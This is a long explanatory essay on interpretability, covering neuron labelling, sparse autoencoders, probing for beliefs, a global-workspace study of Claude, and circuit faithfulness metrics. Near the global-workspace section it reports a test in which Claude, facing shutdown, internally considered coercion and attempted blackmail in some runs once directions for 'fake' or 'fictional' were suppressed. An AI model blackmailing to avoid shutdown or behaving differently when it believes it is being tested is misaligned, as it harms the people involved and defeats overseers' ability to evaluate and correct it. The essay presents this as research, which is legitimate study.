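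On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose measured activations tracked the concept did far better than either group. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The labels could therefore have done better, because the same layers contained groups of neurons that would have worked. But Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour, so their experiment tests the labels as a guide to groups of neurons and cannot refute any single label. Even if a label passed, that alone would not show that the neuron represents the concept, because representation requires further conditions.

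### What the strongest examples leave out

Most labels come from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading these inputs can be in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the inputs that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A label based on any one of these datasets would have seemed convincing but would not have fit the other two.

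Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were the strongest examples for a neuron or random direction, or were chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

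They explain this by how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction within a dataset will therefore often be close together and similar, even if the direction has no consistent meaning. Some trends held more widely. The frequency of a word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 27% of the neuron-word pairs they examined in the novels alone, but for only 7.4% in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

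Random directions did as well as neurons here, but much worse in Network Dissection. The two studies used different models, a language model here and an image classifier in Network Dissection, and also different tests. Bau and colleagues compared each direction with a fixed list of concepts over a whole dataset, whereas Bolukbasi's annotators could report any pattern they noticed in ten sentences. Random directions pass the annotators' test much more easily, which is a reason to trust it less. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets.

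Labels based on the strongest examples also ignore weak activations. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on ten tokens, all "never", and 1 on a thousand other tokens, all unfavourable adjectives. Its ten strongest examples suggest the label "never", but the adjectives account for 91% of its total activation. Such cases help to explain why, according to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), labels from several earlier methods, including Network Dissection, poorly predicted activations on new images. One remedy is to divide a unit's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and label each range separately.

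A unit with several unrelated triggers is harder to label. If a unit is active on 100 negations and 100 dates, "negation" and "date" each describe only half of its activity, and any phrase general enough to cover both will also cover many other things. Researchers have tried joining labels with "or", as in "cat or dog", and weighting them, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Longer labels usually fit better, but a long enough list of alternatives would fit any unit on a limited set of inputs. Researchers must therefore score such labels on inputs they did not use to write them.

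Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, replace a neuron's single label with a measure of how strongly its activity counts for or against any statement about the input. They take a sample of inputs and give more weight to those on which the neuron is more active. The strength is half the natural logarithm of the odds that the statement is true after the weighting, divided by the odds before. If a neuron in a network that recognises handwritten digits has a strength of 2.36 for "the image shows a 3", the weighting multiplies the odds of a 3 by about 112. The same neuron can have a positive strength for several digits, so a second trigger no longer counts as an error.

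To test this method, they took images of each digit and found the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit. Pushing those neurons' activations far in the opposite direction changed the network's answer every time for every digit except 1. They also tried to make the network classify images of other digits as a particular digit by changing the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for that digit, which worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. Because these interventions changed 20 neurons at once, often by large amounts, they test the ranking of neurons more than the description of any one neuron.

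### Asking people about weaker activations

Raters usually see only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, and judge whether a label describes them. This measures only precision, as the table defines it, so the label "animal" would get a perfect score for a unit that responds only to cats and dogs. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses human ratings to estimate the correlation over all inputs.

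Having three people check every image in the dataset would have cost about $600 for one label on one neuron. A small random sample would have been cheaper but might have contained no example of a rare concept. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore sampled mostly images that were likely to affect the result, such as those on which the neuron was very active and in which an automatic image-matching model detected the concept. They weighted each image to correct for its chance of being selected. This method reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the ratings.

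Oikarinen and colleagues' raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters most for rare concepts. If 10 out of 1,000 images show a lizard, a rater with this error rate will mark about 9 of them, but also about 129 images without a lizard. A majority vote among three raters helps, but Bayes' rule, which accounts for how rare the concept is, worked better. If 1% of images contain the concept, two votes out of three raise the probability that a given image contains it to only about 6%, while three out of three raise it to about 75%. Together, the sampling and the use of Bayes' rule reduced the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

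*Beyond Top Activations* (2026) compared popular labelling methods on two image models. Weighted sums of concepts did best overall, ahead of newer methods in which a language model writes the description. Three raters judged 180 images per neuron, and the expected error in each correlation was about 20% to 25%, so a true correlation of 0.4 could easily come out as 0.3 or 0.5. Averages over many neurons will be more precise, so the study is better evidence about the methods than about individual labels.

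### Rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can ask both how well a label fits each dictionary entry and how well the entries rebuild a layer's activations.

Variance explained compares the squared errors of the rebuilt activations with those from always guessing the average. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's performance the rebuilt activations preserve. The researcher replaces the original activations with the rebuilt ones, runs the rest of the model, and records its loss. Suppose the loss is normally 3, rises to 8 when she sets the layer's activations to zero, and is 3.2 with the rebuilt activations. The SAE has then recovered 4.8 of the 5-point increase, or 96%.

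Variance explained and loss recovered can disagree. In a layer with two units, one might always be either 10 or −10 and have no effect on the output, while the other is always either 1 or −1 and decides the verdict. An SAE that rebuilds only the first unit explains 99% of the variance (100 parts out of 101) but loses the information that decides the verdict. Loss recovered would reveal this failure, but because it is an average, it can hide failures on rare kinds of text. It also depends on the SAE's training data. Sharkey and colleagues report an experiment on a small version of GPT-2 in which using the rebuilt activations reduced performance by 10% when the SAE was trained on text for the task, and by 40% when it was trained on general text.

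SAEs seem to miss some of the structure in activations systematically. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study by Engels and others, who found that simple linear formulas could predict much of the error's size and direction from the original activation. Researchers who use SAEs to trace circuits sometimes add an "error node" that puts the missing part back. The model then works normally, but part of its behaviour may depend on what the dictionary failed to capture. A larger dictionary reduces the error but takes more computation. A dictionary with a separate entry for every input would rebuild the activations perfectly without explaining them.

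Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the labels are right, because the calculation doesn't use them. Swapping the labels "negation" and "sport" wouldn't change the variance explained or the loss recovered. The natural language autoencoders that Šekrst and Geld discuss do rebuild the activation from the words of the description, but a false claim may still improve their score. Joshi and colleagues accept low reconstruction error only as evidence that the dictionary is one sparse way to describe the activations, not that it is the only one. They treat the score of an automatically written label as separate evidence, which shows that the label predicts when a dictionary entry will be active on new text, but not what the entry does in the model.

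Labels for SAE entries therefore need the same tests as labels for neurons. There are far too many for people to check. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that the dictionaries for a large model could easily reach hundreds of millions of entries. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, discusses an entry that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad for this entry, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. EleutherAI warns that scoring labels by simulated activations, as Bills and colleagues did, favours labels that are too broad.

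Training an SAE can also create exceptions that no one would guess from the strongest examples. Sharkey and colleagues describe an entry for words that begin with "e" that is inactive on "elephant", because "elephant" has its own entry. Training rewards the SAE for using few entries at a time, which favors using one entry for "elephant" over two. A mismatch may also come from errors in the annotations. Sharkey and colleagues mention an SAE entry that did better than the official labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A score based on those labels would have counted some of the entry's correct responses as mistakes.

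## When does activity represent something, and not merely correlate with it?

A label that predicted a unit's activations perfectly would not show that the unit represents anything. The warmth of a rock carries information about the temperature around it, just as the height of the liquid in a thermometer does. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) considers the natural reply that a thermometer, unlike a rock, has the function of representing temperature. On this view, a representation can be wrong because it is meant to represent something, while information is always true because it is whatever we can learn from a thing's causal history.

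### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this distinction into tests for language models. She proposes that a network's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. Millière and Buckner list nearly the same conditions, but Harding also explains which experiment provides evidence about each. She regards the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a definition.

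Researchers test the information condition with a probe. Suppose half of all reviews contain a negation, so before reading a review we have one bit of uncertainty about whether it contains one, as with a coin toss. A probe reads the activations, assigns 90% probability to one answer every time, and is right 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about negation, and a better probe might extract more. Information therefore comes in degrees, and Harding counts the condition as met when a probe's error on new inputs falls below some threshold. Since complex probes can inflate such results, *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends judging probes on both accuracy and complexity.

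Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) that a network can carry information it does not use. In one version of their experiment, they trained even the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words at the input) from scratch, so no information could have come from embeddings trained on other text. Probes for tense and for the grammatical number of the subject and object still did about equally well whether or not the task required the property being probed.

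In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues tested more directly whether BERT uses the properties that probes recover from it. They erased a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's internal representation, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured how much the predictions changed. They found that a probe's success at recovering a property did not show that BERT used it to predict words.

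Harding asks for a more careful erasure. Nobody knows how the later layers read a property, so the erasure must make the property harder to recover for every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. It must also leave other information intact. Suppose BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" rather than "wave", and we suspect that it relies on the grammatical number of each noun. If erasing number also damages the record of which noun is the subject, we can't tell from a worse answer which of the two BERT had used. Harding suggests considering only probes that are linear and no larger than necessary, but regards the full list of plausible probes as an open problem.

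A network can also use information to different degrees. If BERT chooses the right verb form in 95% of such sentences, and erasing the information about number lowers its accuracy to 90%, BERT either depends on that information only slightly or can get it elsewhere. If accuracy falls to 50%, no better than a coin toss, BERT depends on the information almost entirely.

Misrepresentation matters because researchers want to explain a network's mistakes as well as its successes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to BERT mistaking "waltzes" for a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the activation so that later layers treat "waltzes" as a noun should improve the judgement. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a similar case, in which a small network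 receives two pairs of items and decides whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. If the part of the network that compares one pair treats two different items as the same, this misrepresentation helps explain the wrong answer.

This condition requires only that misrepresentation be possible, so a network either meets it or doesn't, though misrepresentation may explain more of one network's errors than another's. The condition also requires a standard of correctness. Suppose a unit responds to negations and to "not only". If it represented whatever it responded to, it would represent "negation or 'not only'" and could never be wrong. Harding takes the standard from the task. An activation is incorrect if it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property the input lacks, which usually makes the output worse.

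The researcher specifies the task, so what an activation represents depends on her choice. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this dependence for practical work on language processing, but not for a general account of representation. It also leaves misrepresentation out of its conditions for representation, because it holds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

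### From properties to beliefs

Some researchers want to know whether a language model has beliefs, partly so that they can detect when its output contradicts those beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for an internal marker of truth: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Such a marker would distinguish sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false, and would help determine what the model writes. It can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

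To be accurate, the marker must be mostly right about questions on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to find such a marker, but the sentences they used contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein report that when they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had found something that coincided with truth only in affirmative sentences. This problem is hard to avoid because researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts. Most of these facts are also widely accepted and easy to check online, so a marker of either property would score about as well as a marker of truth.

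Coherence requires the model's apparent beliefs to agree with each other. If a probe gives a probability of 90% to "Paris is in France" and 30% to "Paris is not in France", the two add up to 120% instead of 100%. The probe should also give the same probability to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of even and odd should still add up to 100%. Burns and colleagues used coherence to train their probes, but these also proved unreliable on negated sentences. One reason is that other properties can be coherent too, and a marker of what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as a marker of truth.

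Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, so a probe trained on cities should also work for arithmetic. Marks and Tegmark found that even affirmative and negated statements about cities seemed to have different directions for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity in the models of the time. They want uniformity mainly because it makes a marker useful to researchers. A model might track truth in a piecemeal way that current tools cannot follow.

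To count as used, the marker must influence the output as a belief would. Marks and Tegmark switched a model's activations between "true" and "false" while asking it whether statements were true. Systematically worse answers would be evidence of use. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a less direct test, which is to shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and see whether the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammatical number, because the effects of beliefs depend on the model's goals. A model could use true beliefs to inform or to deceive, and its answers would look very different in each case.

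A marker could easily meet these standards unevenly. It might be 95% accurate about geography and 60% about arithmetic, coherent except under negation, and influential when the model answers direct questions but not when it gives advice. On Herrmann and Levinstein's view, calling this marker belief-like would be somewhat helpful, and they set no threshold it must meet. Averaging the four results would be misleading, because a perfectly accurate marker that the model never used would explain nothing about the model's behaviour. Poor results from one probe also wouldn't show that the model lacked beliefs, since the researcher may have found the wrong direction.

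### Logging a model's thoughts

People can believe a proposition, want it to be true, suppose it for the sake of argument, or give it a probability. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability researchers should try to recover all the important attitudes like these. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the content could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if a system represents that banks often deny loans to some group, it might be treating this as a fact or as a goal.

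Chalmers proposes building "thought loggers" that would list a system's attitudes as they arise. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

He finds that existing methods capture only parts of this. In causal tracing, researchers take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and corrupt the input activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer gives that answer. They then restore the original activations at different layers to see which contribute most to bringing "Paris" back. By editing a middle layer identified this way, researchers have made the model answer "Rome" and even advise flying to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower", so the edit does not seem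 to change a stable belief. Probes need examples whose truth the researcher already knows. In artificial settings, they have recovered facts from a description of a miniature world, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but only the kinds of fact that the researchers had prepared for.

Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody anticipated, but these are mostly single concepts. Researchers still need a way to tell which concepts combine into a proposition and what attitude the model takes to it. Some features may not be concepts at all. One is active when Claude 3 Sonnet is sycophantic, but a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can read the propositions directly, but the written reasoning may omit or misstate what led to the answer.

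Better tools would not remove every obstacle. Anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a log of a system's beliefs would have to be selective. What a state represents may also depend on the system's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that its inhabitants' word "water" refers to that liquid, even if everything in their heads is the same as in ours. If Putnam was right, even a complete record of activations might not be enough to determine what those activations represent. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the environment or logging a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

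Some object that AI systems have no minds and therefore no attitudes. Chalmers replies that researchers can define a less demanding notion of attitude that applies even to a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This lets the research proceed, but a log of such attitudes would not show that the system has beliefs like ours.

### The whole system or the single state

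A thought logger would also need a theory of what gives an internal state its content, and nobody has a complete one. In the 1970s, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter could work out from scratch what someone believes, desires and means, a problem they called radical interpretation. Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system and have to "solve for the rest". Davidson allowed the interpreter only the person's behaviour as evidence.

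On this approach, Karl's attitudes are whichever ones make the best overall sense of him, so we cannot identify them one at a time. If he takes an umbrella, he may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect fierce sun and want shade. We can tell which only from the rest of what he says and does. The interpreter must also be charitable, which for Davidson means assuming that Karl's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this assumption with their own standards of accuracy and coherence. Lewis would also attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training.

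Other philosophers start from a particular internal state. In Fred Dretske's theory, the state's content depends on the information it carries, so a neuron that responds to edges at a certain angle represents such edges. Nicholas Shea adds that the information must help to explain how the system performs a function, and that a process such as natural selection or learning must have stabilised that function. Harding uses Shea's account to support her conditions, treating the network's task as the function. In conceptual-role theories, a state's content depends instead on what the state does within the system, such as which inferences it leads to.

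Someone who follows Dretske or Shea can ask what a single direction represents and test the answer with a probe, and on Shea's account also with interventions. But she may also need to know the network's history. A network that had the same weights as the full-sized review network by chance would produce the same activations, but no training would have given it a function, so on a strictly historical view its unit 57 would not represent negation.

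Davidson's interpreter would ignore activations, while Lewis's would treat them as evidence about the whole system. If reading a direction as "true" made everything else the model did unintelligible, the reading would be wrong, even if the probe were very accurate. Failing to find such a direction would not prove that the model had no beliefs, because this approach does not require each belief to have its own location in the network.

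Both approaches have critics. Chalmers observes that interpretation from behaviour alone has fallen out of favour. Herrmann and Levinstein think it works poorly for language models, because they do little besides produce text and we cannot pay them to bet on what they believe. However, we can inspect and alter their internal states much more easily than a person's. Chalmers adds that theories based on how a system uses its states often allow several equally good assignments of content.

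Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like addition or democracy. Theories that use a system's history to determine its function are difficult to apply to language models. These models go through several kinds of training with different objectives, and Harding points out that it is unclear which of these should determine the function. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose a network trained on film reviews makes mistakes on restaurant reviews. Some would call this misrepresentation, but others would not, because the network works as before and only its environment has changed.

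According to Chalmers, philosophers increasingly appeal to both information and use to explain representation. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they follow a probe with an intervention. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to find the activity that corresponded to a black disc on a particular square. This was evidence that the activity carried information about the board. When they changed the activity to the pattern for a white disc, the network made moves more appropriate to the altered board, which was evidence that it used that information.

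### A global workspace in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses similar methods to argue, more ambitiously, that some representations in Anthropic's Claude models play a role like that of the shared workspace in global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processors, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace from which many of them can read.

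To find them, they measured how a small change in an activation affects the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, at that point or later in the text, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This gave one direction per word. They call combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. Since they chose the directions for their effect on what the model says, a connection with verbal report was to be expected, but this choice did not guarantee the J-space's role in reasoning.

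In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". "Spider" was prominent in the J-space, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 similar prompts, random swaps within a category produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

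The researchers then represented the unspoken concepts by another method and split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they kept the concept's J-space activity fixed.

They also tested whether many different operations could use the same J-space content. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76, or 101 at double strength. It failed more often when the original concept had been weak in the J-space. Claude may handle some concepts outside the J-space, or the directions may imperfectly measure how it represents them.

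In another of their experiments, a representation met Harding's use condition for some tasks and not for others. Claude read passages in various languages. When the passage was in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the J-space whatever the task. After the researchers replaced it with "French", Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. Claude must have used some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it did not depend on this representation.

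Gurnee and colleagues also looked for three structural signatures of a workspace. The table gives their main results for Sonnet 4.5.

| Signature | Result | Limit of the match |
|---|---|---|
| A distinct stage of processing | Lasting, abstract content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers | Most of the measurements rely on the J-space directions themselves |
| Limited capacity | About 25 directions active at once, explaining at most 10% of the variance | About six unrelated words from a list fit, but nearly all 80 words from one category do |
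| Broadcast | The next layer's units amplify these directions up to about 10 times as much as random ones | Information passes forwards through the layers, without the brain's recurrent loops |

In one check on the first signature that did not use the J-space, the researchers gave Claude blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations shifted smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, they jumped from one country to the other, which resembles the sudden "ignition" that marks entry to the workspace in the brain.

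This partial agreement supports claims about the properties that Gurnee and colleagues tested. If the J-space carries intermediate steps of reasoning, suppressing it should impair multi-step reasoning more than simple classification. In their experiments, heavy suppression reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero and hardly affected sentiment classification. But we cannot infer the rest of the theory from agreement on these properties. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has the brain's separate processors or recurrent connections, and they are unsure whether representations compete for entry in the same way.

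We couldn't tell how close Claude is to being conscious by counting the matching signatures. Someone who thinks a workspace's functions are enough for consciousness could treat the results as evidence for it, but anyone who considers recurrent loops essential would reject that conclusion however many other signatures matched. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

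The study comes from the company that makes the models, but it had some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that the work changed while they were discussing it with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. Both are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory that the study draws on.

The J-space also illustrates Chalmers's point that active concepts do not reveal attitudes. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. "Leverage", "threatening" and "murder" appeared in the J-space before the model wrote anything. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was considering coercion, but it did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The words alone could equally be part of a plan, a rejected option or a guess about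 where the story was going.

Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared too. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these words and related ones, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This is evidence that the directions influenced its behaviour. Before calling them a belief that the scenario was a test, we would also want to know whether they distinguish real situations from invented ones, stay consistent when someone rephrases the scenario, and work the same way in other settings.

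## How much of a behaviour does a circuit account for?

A researcher who proposes a circuit names the components a network needs to produce a behaviour and the connections between them. Knowing what one piece of activity represents isn't enough to identify the other components. She can test the circuit by disabling the rest of the network and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, but the result depends heavily on how she does each.

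### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for such tests in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's preference by its logit difference, the score it gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John", before it converts scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

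The circuit Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to direct attention away from "John", and another group copies the remaining name to the output. Two heads make the right answer less likely, which Wang and colleagues suspect helps the model avoid large penalties when it is wrong.

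To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. These averages preserve what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but lose information about which name is repeated. The researchers then judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

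A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model. With the circuit's 26 heads as the only attention heads left running, the average logit difference fell by 0.46 to 3.10, which is 87% of the whole model's. But all the MLP layers, which process each position separately, also kept running, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The 87% therefore measures the performance of the 26 heads together with every MLP.

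Completeness requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them. A researcher who found just one would have a perfectly faithful circuit but an incomplete account. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads from both the circuit and the whole model and compared the results. If F is the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K the set removed, the incompleteness score is

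|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This score should be small for every set of heads K. It was small when K was a random set or a whole group of similar heads, but a search for the worst case found sets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the two opposing heads, was about as faithful but did worse on the easier completeness tests, a difference that faithfulness alone would not have shown.

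A minimal circuit has no unnecessary components. If two components are identical, removing one has no effect while the other still works, so Wang and colleagues allowed a set K of other heads to be removed before testing each head. A head passed if they could find a K for which removing that head as well changed the logit difference. Every head changed it by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

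Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, but the result still supports their account on sentences they did not use to build it.

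### From effects to percentages

The 87% compares the circuit's score with the model's and treats a logit difference of zero as no performance at all. A more general formula takes its baseline from a corrupted input, which lacks the information needed for the task:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

The clean score comes from the normal input, and the patched score from the run with the intervention. If the clean score is 4.0, the corrupted score 0.5 and the patched score 3.3, recovery is (3.3 − 0.5) ÷ (4.0 − 0.5), or 80%. For a circuit, the baseline can instead be the network's score with every component ablated.

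With several prompts, the order of averaging and dividing matters. In this example, the corrupted score is zero for both prompts.

| | Clean | Patched | Recovery | Recovery capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 150% | 100% |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.75 | 100% | 75% |

Recovery is 50% on one prompt and 150% on the other, so the average is 100%. Dividing the average patched score by the average clean score gives 70%, because this method gives more weight to the prompt with the larger effect, where recovery was 50%. Capping each prompt's recovery at 100% before averaging gives 75%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses a capped score, which prevents one prompt's excess from offsetting another's shortfall but treats 150% recovery as a perfect match.

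Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and got substantially higher percentages when they divided first. A few prompts had recoveries of tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal. For example, if they are 0.02 and 0, a patched score of 2 counts as 10,000%. Even without these extremes, scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

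*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) avoids small denominators by counting how often the patched model still ranks the right answer above the wrong one. Both prompts in the table would pass this test, for a score of 100%, but the test doesn't measure how much the preference changed.

Faithfulness scores below 0 or above 1 are common, and they can't be read as a share of the behaviour in the ordinary sense. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits found on one version of a task, both on that version and on others. The 817 scores ranged from −0.85 to 2.49, and 125 of them were below 0 or above 1. A circuit scores below 0 when it does worse than the fully ablated model, and above 1 when it does better than the whole model.

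### What replaces the rest of the network

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether they did so at every position in the text or only at some, and whether they replaced activations with averages or with activations from other inputs. These choices strongly affected the indirect-object circuit's score.

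Ablating a component changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes only what one of them receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, at the positions the circuit specified, the median score was well over 100%. They consider this the closest test of the original hypothesis. The scores were lower when they used activations from another sentence in place of averages, and when they ablated at every position. The circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary", followed by "John gave") than when it came second.

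A small network helps explain why no single ablation is correct. Its designers compiled it from a short program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position in a string of letters, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about each letter's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing this connection's activations with those from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection appears irrelevant. But setting the activations to zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection appear essential.

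Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on such networks, and all three seemed to make mistakes. But the methods ablated components using activations from other inputs, while the reference circuits contained the connections needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both and applied every method to connections, all three recovered the reference circuits perfectly.

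The choice of ablation therefore helps to define the behaviour that the circuit has to explain. If the components outside an indirect-object circuit are set to zero, the circuit must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If they are replaced with their averages over similar sentences, those averages already carry the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to determine which name. A researcher who reports 87% without specifying the ablation has only partly described what was measured.

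Another problem with running a circuit alone is that all the components outside it then send it artificial signals. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) argues that one circuit may score higher than another because it works better with those signals, even if it is a worse account of what the intact model does. To look for such cases, it compares pairs of equally large circuits and counts how often the one with the higher faithfulness score does worse on a separate test of behaviour.

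### When other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the two heads that normally oppose the right answer opposed it less. Wang and colleagues added eight of the replacements to the circuit as "backup" heads. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them, but they did not test this.

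Compensation may also depend on the kind of ablation. A backup component that compensates when another component's output is set to zero may not do so when that output is replaced with a normal-looking one from a different sentence.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore reports two scores. Faithfulness measures how much performance remains when a researcher patches everything outside the circuit. "Kill" measures how much performance drops when she patches the circuit itself, as a share of the drop from patching all the candidate components. In both tests, the remaining components recompute their activations, so they can compensate.

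If a model has two identical circuits and either is enough to produce a behaviour, one circuit alone has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill score of 0. Both circuits together score 1 on each measure. One component from a chain of ten that must all work has the opposite scores. Removing it stops the behaviour, so its kill score is 1, but it can't produce the behaviour alone, so its faithfulness is 0. Researchers need both scores to tell a redundant circuit from an incomplete one.

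### Causal scrubbing

Two researchers might choose exactly the same components, and so get the same scores on all the measures above, but disagree about what each component does. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test the proposed roles too. If a component only registers whether a number is above 3, the network should work just as well when the component's activation for 8 is replaced with its activation for 5. Causal scrubbing makes every such swap that a hypothesis allows and checks whether the network still works.

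Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether at least one of the first two is above 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C is irrelevant. We start with the input (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is yes, and work backwards from the output:

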